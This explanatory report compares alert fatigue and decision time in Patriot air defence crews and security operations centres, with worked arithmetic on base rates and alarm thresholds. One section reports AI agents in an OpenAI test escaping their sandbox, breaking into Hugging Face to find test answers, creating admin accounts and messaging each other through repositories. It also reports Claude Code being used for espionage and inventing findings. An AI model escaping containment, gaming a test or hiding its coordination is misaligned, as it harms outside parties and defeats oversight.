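# Alert fatigue and human decision time in automated air defence and cyber security operations

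## From detection to response: the people and machines involved

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response when people receive many alerts, most of them false or unimportant. An alert is a machine's message that something may be an attack and needs human judgement. Air defence crews assess aircraft and missiles on a radar screen, while a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks, assesses signs of intrusion. Both depend on software to pick out what they should examine. Both may also have little decision time, which is the time left for human judgement between detection and the last moment when a response can work.

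A false positive, or false alarm, is an alert with no attack behind it. A missed attack is a real one that draws no alert, or whose alert somebody wrongly dismisses. The base rate is the share of all observed events that are real attacks, while precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. The last two are easy to confuse. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The paper gives this as an example of a low base rate, but a share of alerts is a measure of precision. A low base rate does reduce precision, even when the detector is accurate.

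### An aircraft on a Patriot radar

Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system that entered service in 1984. The U.S. Army manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes in unusual detail which jobs the crew does and which the computer does, although the equipment has changed since then.

The basic unit is the firing battery, which has one radar, up to eight launchers, and a truck-mounted shelter that holds the controls. During a battle, the shelter is the only part with people in it. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles, and a third soldier runs the radios. One console is for starting and monitoring engagements. The person at the other is responsible for making sure the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft.

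Up to six batteries answer to a battalion, where a tactical director and an assistant sit at similar consoles. They have no radar of their own and see what the batteries send them. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army manual, describes separate voice circuits to the brigade above, one for the directors to discuss identification and another for their assistants to discuss engagements.

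When an aircraft enters the battery's sector, the software steers the radar beam, detects the aircraft and begins a track, which is a running record of its position. The battery reports the track to the battalion, whose computer compares it with reports from other batteries to determine whether they are following the same object. If they are, it sends back any identification the object already has. The battalion computer can hold only a limited number of tracks. When it is full, it automatically drops the least threatening ones, starting with tracks from remote sources, then friendly aircraft and distant, low-threat hostile ones.

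The battery and the battalion can see different information. An operator in the battery can narrow the radar's search, though the Army advised against it because a target might then appear late or not at all. The battalion receives a message when this happens, but the sector boundaries on its map do not change. A director who missed the message would see more coverage on the map than the radar was providing.

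The next step is to establish what the object is. In its general air and missile defence manual of December 2020, the U.S. Army distinguishes classification, which establishes the type of object (such as a cruise missile), from identification, which establishes whether it is friendly or hostile. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio challenge and reply that lets an aircraft show it is friendly. On Patriot, as the U.S. Army described it in 1987, a valid reply to the military challenge known as Mode 4 earns the label "true friend", which an operator can remove but cannot assign. For other aircraft, the computer adds up points for and against, using criteria that staff load before the battle, and assigns a label such as friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The number of points for each criterion is secret. Operators can also assign most identities by hand, but the Army preferred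 the automatic method, which it considered faster, more reliable and more consistent, and wanted operators free to handle unusual cases.

The computer then ranks the eligible targets from most to least threatening. The rules of engagement state when a crew may fire. The order to fire must come from someone with engagement authority, who may be at a level of command well above the battery. The U.S. Army uses the term "kill chain" for the linked series of commanders who can authorise an engagement. When the battalion orders an engagement in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the tactical director's assistant presses "engage" and an alert appears on the battery's console. The operator there acknowledges the alert and also presses "engage".

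After launch, the radar picks up the missile and the battery's computer guides it towards the target. Near the end of its flight, the missile receives radar energy reflected from the target and sends its measurements to the ground, where the computer uses them to correct the missile's course until intercept.

A crew can still stop the missile in this interval. The *Intercept Procedures Textbook* defines "hold fire" as an emergency order to stop firing on a target and destroy any missiles already in flight. An Army standard for display symbols, *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, provides a separate marker, "engage hold", to show that an automatic engagement is on hold. A cruder method is to switch off the Patriot radar, which destroys any missiles in flight but also makes the battery lose all its tracks, leaving the crew briefly unable to track anything else.

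Warships follow much the same sequence. The U.S. Army lists the steps as surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess the result, and notes that the other services take similar actions under different names. A ship's crew does this work in the combat information centre, which brings together radar, radio and weapons information. Operators there follow contacts and report them up the chain of command. The captain, or an officer to whom the captain has delegated the decision, can order or forbid a shot. Usually nobody on board can see the target with the naked eye, so the captain relies on the displays and on what the operators say about them.

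### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" if the system needs their approval to act, and "on the loop" if the system acts unless they stop it. The Patriot air defence system has a mode for each arrangement.

In semi-automatic mode the computer detects, ranks and recommends, but an operator must order every engagement. In automatic mode it works down the queue and fires while the operators watch and can override it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call these management by consent and management by exception, and say operators have about 15 seconds to veto in automatic mode. The modes also fit a well-known scale of ten levels of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce in *The Human Side of Automation*. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion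 only if the operator approves, while at level six it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time.

Identification has its own automatic and manual settings, separate from the engagement switch, so a crew can control the launch while software labels the target "hostile". An operator who approves a shot based on that label still makes a decision, but the software has already made much of the judgement.

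Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, recalls in *Patriot Wars* that one of the contractor's engineers told him the control logic for automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard. Safeguard was an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-autonomous firing made sense there because risk tolerance in a nuclear war would be very high. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and mistaken identity is much more likely, and the first guidance to units was to leave automatic mode off.

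When Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the steps of each engagement were too many and too quick for a person to approve one by one. Crews used automatic mode, and the Army came away confident in it. Hawley objects mainly to the all-or-nothing form of this automation, because operators have few points at which they can influence the engagement logic once the system is in automatic mode. He still accepts that a mass missile attack calls for a high level of automation, since people could not keep up if they insisted on approving each shot. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, which showed the danger of using automatic mode without preparing crews to supervise it.

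### An alert in a security operations centre

In a SOC, the chain starts with a logged event. Suppose a word processor on an accountant's laptop opens a command window, which it has little reason to do. Monitoring software on the laptop records the event and sends it to a central system that collects records from across the organisation. The event matches one of that system's detection rules, which are written conditions describing suspicious activity, and the system produces an alert.

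By this point, software has filtered out nearly all events. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioner reports of tens to hundreds of billions of events a day at large companies, and hundreds to thousands of alerts per shift. These are rough industry figures, but any plausible number of raw events would be too many for people to read.

The alert then goes to a first-line analyst for triage, a quick sorting into alerts to investigate and alerts to close. This analyst typically sees a severity score, the name of the rule and a few lines of surrounding records. A senior analyst investigates the alerts passed on, checking where the document came from, whether other laptops opened it and what the command window did next. Ndichu and colleagues call these jobs Tier 1 and Tier 2, and add a Tier 3 of specialists who do forensic work and hunt for intruders that no rule has caught.

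If the intrusion looks real, the team tries to contain it, for example by isolating the laptop or disabling the accountant's account. An analyst can often do this alone for a single machine. When losing a system would hurt the business, as with the payroll server, the decision usually passes to an incident lead, who coordinates the response and has to weigh the harm the intruder could do against the harm of an outage. The incident lead has the widest power to disconnect systems but typically knows the evidence only from what the analysts report.

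In the filtering stage that Ndichu and colleagues describe, software removes alerts that are very likely harmless, so they never reach the first analyst. The Patriot computer similarly drops low-threat tracks when its memory is full. In both systems, a person can overrule the machine only on the items that remain on the screen.

Their survey also tries to make alert fatigue measurable, with three quantities:

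- the false positive rate, which in their definition is the share of harmless alerts that an analyst wrongly marks as malicious;
- the uninvestigated rate, the share of all alerts on which nobody reaches a decision;
- the loss of decision quality, ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is the analyst's accuracy after t hours of a shift.

On this account, fatigue emerges when at least one of these measures passes a limit that each site sets for itself. The rate of uninvestigated alerts is the easiest to count, but it would also rise in a SOC whose analysts were attentive and rested if there were too few of them. The loss of accuracy over a shift is closer to what people usually mean by fatigue, but measuring it requires someone to establish afterwards which alerts were real.

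### Observe, orient, decide, act

John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described conflict as a repeating cycle of four steps: observe what is happening, orient (make sense of it using what one already knows), decide, and act. He argued that the side that runs through the cycle faster gains an advantage, because its opponent is responding to a situation that has already changed. A table in Hawley's report applies the four steps to Patriot, and they fit a SOC too.

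| Step | Patriot | SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Radar detects and tracks; software classifies the object. The crew adds outside information. | Sensors record events; detection rules turn some of them into alerts. |
| Orient | Software scores identity and ranks threats. The crew applies the rules of engagement. | Software filters, ranks and links alerts. Analysts add what they know about the organisation. |
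| Decide | Semi-automatic: an operator approves. Automatic: the system fires unless an operator halts it. | An analyst closes or escalates the alert; an incident lead rules on costly steps. |
| Act | Software launches and guides the missile. An operator can abort it in flight. | An analyst, or software on standing instructions, isolates a machine or disables an account. |

Software does most of the observing in both columns and, at least on Patriot, most of the acting. Arguments about human control tend to focus on the "decide" row. The "orient" row deserves as much attention, because that is where a blip is classified as a hostile aircraft or a log entry as a high-severity alert, and a person with only seconds to respond has little chance to redo that work.

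### Where the two settings part

A missile crew cannot correct a mistaken launch once the missile hits, but a SOC can reverse most containment, for example by reconnecting a laptop or restoring an account. Exceptions include wiping a disk, which may destroy the only copy of some data, and cutting off a hospital system, which can harm patients before anyone restores it. For an ordinary laptop, a SOC can let software act first and have a person check afterwards, which a missile battery cannot safely do.

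The pace of the work also differs, since an air defence crew may wait months for a real target while a first-line analyst closes alerts all day. Hawley recalls that in 2004 Major General Michael Vane, whose email led to the Army Research Laboratory's study of the Patriot shootdowns, asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". At the precision measured in that one large SOC, an analyst would go through about ten thousand alerts for each one linked to a real attack.

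## How much time is left for a human judgement

The "one minute of panic" in Major General Vane's question is about right for a crew facing a subsonic missile that flies just above the sea. Against a supersonic missile at the same height, the crew may have only a few seconds. A short calculation shows why this gap is larger than the difference in speed would suggest. The same calculation, with other numbers, applies to drones and network intrusions.

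### Decision time as a subtraction

The starting figure is the time a target needs to fly from the point where the radar first sees it to the closest point at which the crew can accept an interception. Any nearer, wreckage or an intact warhead may still hit the ship or base. The crew cannot spend all of that time thinking. The radar and its computer need some of it to form a track and classify the object, the interceptor needs some to fly out, and a cautious commander keeps some in reserve for a second shot. Decision time is what remains:

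T = (D − d)/v − t₁ − d/u − t₂

Here D is the distance at first detection, d is the closest acceptable distance for an interception, v is the target's speed and u is the interceptor's speed. Tracking and classification take t₁, and t₂ is the time reserved for a second shot. The formula assumes that the target flies straight towards the radar, that the launcher stands beside the radar, and that the target and the interceptor each keep a constant speed.

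For a low-flying missile, the curve of the Earth sets D, so a more powerful radar at the same height would not detect the missile any sooner. The radar horizon in kilometres is about 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. The factor 4.12 accounts for the atmosphere bending radar waves slightly downwards, which extends the radar's range a little beyond the visible horizon. For a radar 16 m above the sea and a missile at 4 m, the horizon is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or 24.7 km.

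Suppose the system needs 10 seconds to form a track, the interceptor flies at 900 metres per second, and the crew wants the interception no closer than 5 km and keeps no reserve.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from 24.7 km to 5 km | 66 s | 22 s |
| Forming a track | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | −6 s | −6 s |
| Decision time | 50 s | 6 s |

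The second missile is three times as fast as the first, so its flight lasts 22 seconds instead of 66. Because tracking and interception take 16 seconds in both cases, the crew has only 6 seconds to decide instead of 50, or about an eighth of the time. At about 1,270 metres per second, tracking and interception would take up the whole flight, and a person could take part only by approving the shot beforehand.

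Reserving time for a second shot also takes a larger share of the decision time for the faster missile. If the crew reserves 10 seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit and to launch another, it still has 40 seconds to decide about the slower missile but none for the faster one.

Saving a few seconds matters most when the crew has little time. Forming the track in 5 seconds instead of 10 nearly doubles the decision time for the faster missile, from 6 seconds to 11, but adds only a tenth for the slower one. Raising the radar helps more. At 100 m, on a hill or an aircraft, its horizon against the faster missile extends to about 49 km, which gives the crew 34 seconds instead of 6, a larger gain than any amount of practice at the console could provide.

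Only part of the 50 seconds is left for thinking, because in that time somebody also has to notice the track, read the identity the software has given it, perhaps ask another unit by radio, get an order from whoever holds engagement authority, and press the button.

### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile climbs high enough for distant radars and satellites to see it early, so the figures are in minutes. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, gives flight times for two Iraqi types: six to seven minutes for the Al Hussein and three to four for the Al Samoud. He also breaks a Patriot engagement into timed stages:

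- about 20 seconds for the radar and outside sensors to detect the launch;
- 10 to 60 seconds for the officer in charge, helped by an assistant, to verify the launch, the predicted point of impact and the identity of the target;
- about 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor.

These timings come from a student's case study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which credits them to an Army air defence command, and are best treated as rough. They add up to between 50 and 100 seconds before launch. The machine stages take 40 seconds in both cases, so all the variation comes from the human stages, which take 10 seconds (a fifth of the total) in the shortest sequence and 60 seconds (three fifths) in the longest.

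If an Al Samoud flies for three minutes, the longest sequence leaves 80 seconds for the interceptor's flight and every delay that the list omits. Even that assumes someone detects the missile at launch and passes the warning on at once. If the crew has to wait until the missile enters the search sector of the battery's radar, much of the flight is already over.

The total flight time is therefore a poor guide to how much time anyone has to make a judgement. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about one minute, and operators in automatic mode have roughly 15 seconds to exercise a veto, according to Cummings and colleagues. Even a warning of nuclear attack leaves national leaders only minutes to decide.

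### Slow drones in large numbers

A propeller-driven attack drone is slow enough that, by the formula, the crew seems to have enough time to decide. If the drone flies at 50 metres per second, about 180 km/h, and every other number stays the same as in the missile example, it takes 394 seconds to cover the distance. The crew then has 379 seconds to decide, more than six minutes.

But drones rarely arrive alone. If ten arrive together and one crew must judge them one after another, each gets 38 seconds. If sixty arrive, each gets just over 6 seconds, the same as the single supersonic missile. These figures somewhat overstate the pressure, because several crews can share a raid and a crew that recognises a formation may not need to examine every drone in it. But they also leave out the added pressure of deciding which drones justify an expensive interceptor before the crew runs out of them.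 Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems* quotes a British officer working with NATO who described Russia's use of cheap Shahed drones as a deliberate attempt to exhaust the best interceptors.

Russia now also launches fast, jet-propelled drones in large numbers. Ukraine's prime minister, Sergii Koretskyi, said that Russia launched 2,100 of them and 136 missiles in the first three weeks of September 2026, Military Times reported. That is an average of 100 jet drones a day across the whole country, or about one every 14 minutes, though an attacker gains by bunching them. According to the same report, defenders sometimes have only a few seconds to decide whether to fire on one of these drones.

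A slower interceptor leaves less time for a decision, because it has to launch earlier. This matters because many defenders now want to replace missiles with cheap interceptor drones, which fly much more slowly. Suppose a jet drone approaches at 140 metres per second, in the same geometry as before, and the defender launches an interceptor drone that flies at 100 metres per second. The interceptor drone takes 50 seconds to reach the 5 km line, compared with 6 for the missile, so decision time falls from about 125 seconds to 81. Jet drones fly high, so a radar would usually detect them from further away than 24.7 km, and both decision times would be longer. The interceptor drone would still have to launch 44 seconds earlier than the missile.

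### Minutes lost between people

In every calculation so far, the information reaches the person who decides as soon as the computer has it. In Ukraine, units sometimes still pass operational decisions by chat app or telephone, according to Military Times. Anika Kempter, a senior engineer at the Dutch software company Intelic, told the outlet that replacing this human communication with automated systems takes minutes off the time between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. Intelic sells such a system, but the claim is plausible. In the last example, a one-minute telephone call would cut the 81 seconds to 21.

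Intelic tested its software at a disused Dutch airbase in late September 2026. The software combined radars, cameras and other sensors to pick out a mock enemy drone, and a reconnaissance drone confirmed the identification by image recognition. A person then decided to launch the interceptor. The company's founder said the process could run without that person.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026) calls the time needed to turn information into coordinated action one of the alliance's most pressing vulnerabilities. The project it describes, Next Generation Targeting, aims to shorten that time with shared data and AI tools. IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* reports that the project aims to cut the time between information and decision by more than 50%, with people keeping authority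 over engagements.

NATO has linked the work to a series of trials in 2026. In August, the Baltic Trust exercise in Latvia brought together 650 people from 24 nations to connect sensors, jammers and command systems from different manufacturers, which would otherwise need someone to relay data between them. FUSE, another experiment in Latvia in the autumn, ran for nearly two weeks and included the targeting project. Afterwards NATO said its next step was to assess the findings, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*, so the 50% is still only a goal. Passing targeting data across a national border is harder still. A NATO brigadier told Rozouvan in May that the alliance hoped to do this for the first time by the end of the year, between at least two member states (*NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*).

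How much a 50% cut in the time spent on calls and messages would help depends on the target. If they take four minutes, halving them frees two, which is about a third of the decision time for a single propeller drone. Against the low-flying supersonic missile, even two minutes is too long, so the crew needs to have authority to fire already when the missile appears.

The people who judge targets may also not get the minutes saved. NATO Allied Command Transformation writes that the project can shrink staffs and let them track and validate more targets. If half the staff handles twice the targets, each person has four times as many to judge, which would more than cancel a halving of the delay. The plan would also feed rules of engagement and legal thresholds into the targeting system, so whoever writes those settings would make part of the judgement before the engagement begins.

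### How quickly an intruder spreads

A security team can do a similar subtraction. It starts with the time an attacker needs to get from the first machine to others on the network, which security companies call breakout time. It then subtracts the time until a detector raises an alert, the time the alert waits in a queue, and the time it takes to isolate a machine once somebody gives the order.

The fastest cyber attacks were already too quick for human judgement more than twenty years ago. Slammer, which spread across the internet in January 2003, was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. David Moore and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak that year and found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At the early rate, the number of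 infected machines would have grown more than a hundredfold while an administrator spent one minute reading the first alert. Microsoft had released a fix about six months before, and the organisations that escaped did so mostly because of steps they had taken earlier, such as installing it.

Slammer only copied itself, but most intruders want to steal data or extort money and have to find their way around first, which gives defenders more time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to break out in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) adds from the same data that in one case intruders began stealing data within four minutes of first access. It also gives the average as a 65% improvement on the year before. If that means 65% faster, the average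 fell by 40%, from about 48 minutes.

All of these figures come from a company that sells fast detection and response. The average breakout time covers only intruders who got past the first machine, because those whom defenders stop there never break out. With times as short as 27 seconds in the range, the average is also a poor guide to a typical case.

The security industry has long used a target called 1-10-60 for its own speed: one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remedy it. A team that met the first two targets would use 11 of the 29 minutes and have 18 left to isolate the machine. The sixty minutes for the remedy no longer fit, and neither does a long wait in the queue. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike data, therefore goes too far when it declares the rule obsolete. In the 27-second case, however, the attacker has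 moved on before the minute for detection is up.

### The pace of intrusions run by AI

The two best-documented cases so far of AI systems carrying out an attack themselves do not fit the expectation that 27 seconds will become normal.

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

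The people behind the campaign still approved its main steps. In one sequence the report describes, the AI worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and use a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and giving permission. In another, the AI spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to take. Staying in the loop was little burden to the attackers because they made a few decisions at long intervals and could choose when to make them, which defenders cannot do. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns of future attacks that run from start to finish with no person involved, which would also weaken people's ability to de-escalate.

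The attackers used Claude to carry out several operations per second, but each intrusion was still not quick. A single stage took one to four hours, longer than CrowdStrike's 29-minute average for breakout, though the two figures measure different things. This may be partly because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. Using Claude did let the group work on many targets at once with few people.

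Anthropic spent the ten days after detecting the campaign mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company has an interest in how readers see its product, and it can observe only the use of its own models.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had no human operator. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and extracts from a later Hugging Face timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

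| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | The agents take the first action that Hugging Face could later recover |
| 11 July, a Saturday | They first run commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July | They hold administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | They take the last recovered action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
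| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents went from one compromised server process to control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole period of nearly 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed. Neither pace is faster than people can work. A team that had understood on Saturday evening what was happening would have had hours to respond before the agents reached the other servers.

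The failed attempts made the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face harder to understand. Hugging Face writes in its technical timeline, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones. The security training organisation SANS points out that the early probes were individually too weak to trigger an alert to a person. A person spending one minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need 293 hours, more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face's staff used AI tools to reconstruct the attack and say they did in hours what would usually take days.

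Hugging Face did have software that could put the signals together. It uses a language model to sort its security records, and the company says that correlating those signals revealed the compromise. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a secondary account, says that the system made the connection but failed to alert the team on call. That is consistent with one of the repairs Hugging Face lists. After the intrusion spread over a weekend, the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

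Accounts conflict on how long the gap lasted. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended with the last recovered action, on Monday 13 July, the detection was on Saturday. Hugging Face's statement, published on Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week", and Tech Trenches dates the containment to 16 July. Depending on which account is right, the first responder began work either within hours of the first command on a server or about two days later.

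OpenAI noticed even later. On 17 July, its staff contacted Hugging Face as ordinary customers to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July came six days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face and concerned activity on OpenAI's own network, where agents were still active. People then responded quickly. They began stopping the test runs the same day, and in the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to exchange messages.

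They could have begun much earlier. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using such a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. Their staff closed some of the security holes, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume.

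## Why most alarms are false

How long a person can spend on one alert depends partly on how many others are waiting, and most of those are usually false. Badly written software is one cause, and the rarity of real attacks is another. When attacks make up a tiny share of what a detector examines, even a very accurate detector raises far more false alerts than true ones.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

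Suppose software examines 1,000,000 events on a network each day, and 20 of them belong to attacks. The software flags 95% of the attack events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. That gives 19 true alerts (95% of 20) and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,980). Precision is therefore 19 out of 1,019, or just under 2%.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared:

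precision = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the base rate, d is the detection rate (the share of attack events that the software flags) and f is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless events that it flags). In the example, pd is 0.000019 and (1 − p)f is about 0.001, roughly fifty times as large.

Better detection would hardly raise precision, which would still be about 2% if the software caught all 20 attack events. For true and false alerts to be equal in number, the software would have to flag only about one harmless event in 50,000 (f ≈ 0.002%) instead of one in 1,000.

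Accuracy, the share of events that a detector classifies correctly, does not reveal the problem. This detector classifies about 99.9% of events correctly, but software that never raised an alert would score about 99.998%. Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) write in *Cutting the Fuse* that researchers report detectors with more than 99% accuracy, while security teams still receive far more alerts than they can handle.

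The phrase "false-positive rate" causes confusion because people use it both for the share of harmless events that trigger an alert and for the share of alerts that are false. A vendor who advertises a rate of 0.1% and an analyst who complains of 98% may be describing the same product.

### Axelsson's argument

In 2000 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test result by the test's accuracy alone, ignoring how rare the condition is. If a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

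Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that produced 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives the same base rate as the example above. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision would be 66%. If the detector caught only 70% of attacks, precision would fall to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2% even with perfect detection. He concluded that the main limit on a detector's usefulness was how well it suppressed false alarms.

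He then compared the target of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times the target. The best detectors that looked for known traces of particular attacks came close to it. However, one of the main tests used simulated traffic, and detection fell sharply when the attacks were unfamiliar. For several systems, he estimated that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alerts would be real at his imaginary site.

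The argument depends on numbers that Axelsson openly assumed, and he acknowledged that nobody had tested how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. But the mathematics holds for other numbers too, and Ndichu and colleagues still count the base rate among the main causes of alert fatigue.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A detector typically gives each event a score and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the choice of threshold from the detector's sensitivity, which is how well its scores distinguish attacks from harmless events.

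If a detector's scores for attacks and for harmless events form two bell curves of equal width, its sensitivity is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The detector in the worked example has a sensitivity of about 4.7. Its owner can raise the threshold until true and false alerts are equal in number, but the detector will then miss more attacks. Catching 95% of attack events with so few false alerts would take a sensitivity of about 5.8.

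| | Attack events caught, out of 20 | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 19 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Same detector, higher threshold | 14 | 14 | 50% |
| More sensitive detector | 19 | 19 | 50% |

Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also raises more false alarms. Axelsson gives the example of identifying clowns by their large red noses, which would also count Rudolph the reindeer as a clown while finding all the real ones.

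Detectors usually gain sensitivity from better evidence. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) examines a detection rule that raises an alert whenever an outsider requests the administrator page of ColdFusion, a program for running websites. Most of its false alerts concern servers that do not have ColdFusion. If the rule also checked the server's reply, it could raise an alert only when the request had succeeded. This change would remove false alerts without hiding a successful break-in, whereas a higher threshold might hide one.

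Researchers often summarise sensitivity as the probability that a randomly chosen true alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect scoring 1. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, report an average of 0.92 for their best way of ranking alerts, against 0.72 for ranking by severity label alone. The improvement is large, but the measure does not account for the base rate. With a value of 0.92 and 1,000 false alerts in the queue, a true alert would still rank below about 80 of them on average.

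### The best threshold

The best threshold depends on how common attacks are and on the loss from each kind of mistake. Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss, and assume that correct decisions cause no loss. If an event has probability q of being an attack, the expected loss is qM for staying silent and (1 − q)F for raising an alarm. Raising an alarm therefore has the lower expected loss when q/(1 − q) is greater than F/M.

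To apply this to a piece of evidence, we need its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is an attack than if it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, q/(1 − q) equals the likelihood ratio multiplied by p/(1 − p). The rule for the best threshold follows:

raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds [(1 − p)/p] × (F/M)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) states the same rule in terms of probability. An alert should be passed on for investigation when q, the probability that it is real, is at least F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the rule in simulation on a standard network dataset, without human analysts.

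In the worked example, the detector produces 1,000 false alarms a day and prevents 19 misses, so it is worth running if a miss costs more than about 53 times as much as a false alarm. That is easy to believe when a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time and a serious breach costs millions. Ndichu and colleagues cite a 2024 IBM estimate of $4.88 million for the average breach.

On those figures almost any alert would be worth raising, which helps explain why security teams receive so many. But the rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which is no longer true once the queue is full. Wu and colleagues say, from their own experience, that a ten-person team can process only about 300 alerts a day. If such a team receives 1,000, each extra false alert may keep it from reading a true one. Repeated false alarms also do more harm than taking up time, because they reduce the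 attention people give to the next alert.

### How war changes the threshold

A false alarm can lead an air defence crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, and a miss can mean losing the ship or base. War usually raises the base rate of attacks, and it may also make a miss more damaging, for example if losing one radar exposes a whole city. The following example uses invented numbers to show how strongly the two changes combine.

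| | Peacetime | War |
|---|---|---|
| Share of radar tracks that are hostile | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Equal | Five times as high |
| Likelihood ratio needed to fire | Above 9,999 | Above 1.8 |
| Probability of a hostile target needed to fire | Above 50% | Above 17% |

In peacetime the crew needs evidence that is about 10,000 times as probable from an attacker as from anyone else. In war, evidence less than twice as probable is enough. Most of the difference comes from the higher base rate, which alone lowers the requirement from 9,999 to 9. The greater weight given to a miss then lowers it to 1.8. At that threshold there is a five in six chance that the target is not hostile, but the crew should still fire if its commanders stand by the weights they have given to each kind of error.

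War also brings more friendly aircraft into the same airspace. If one friendly track in 100 looks suspicious enough to pass the threshold, ten friendly flights a day would lead to one mistaken engagement every ten days, and 500 would lead to five a day.

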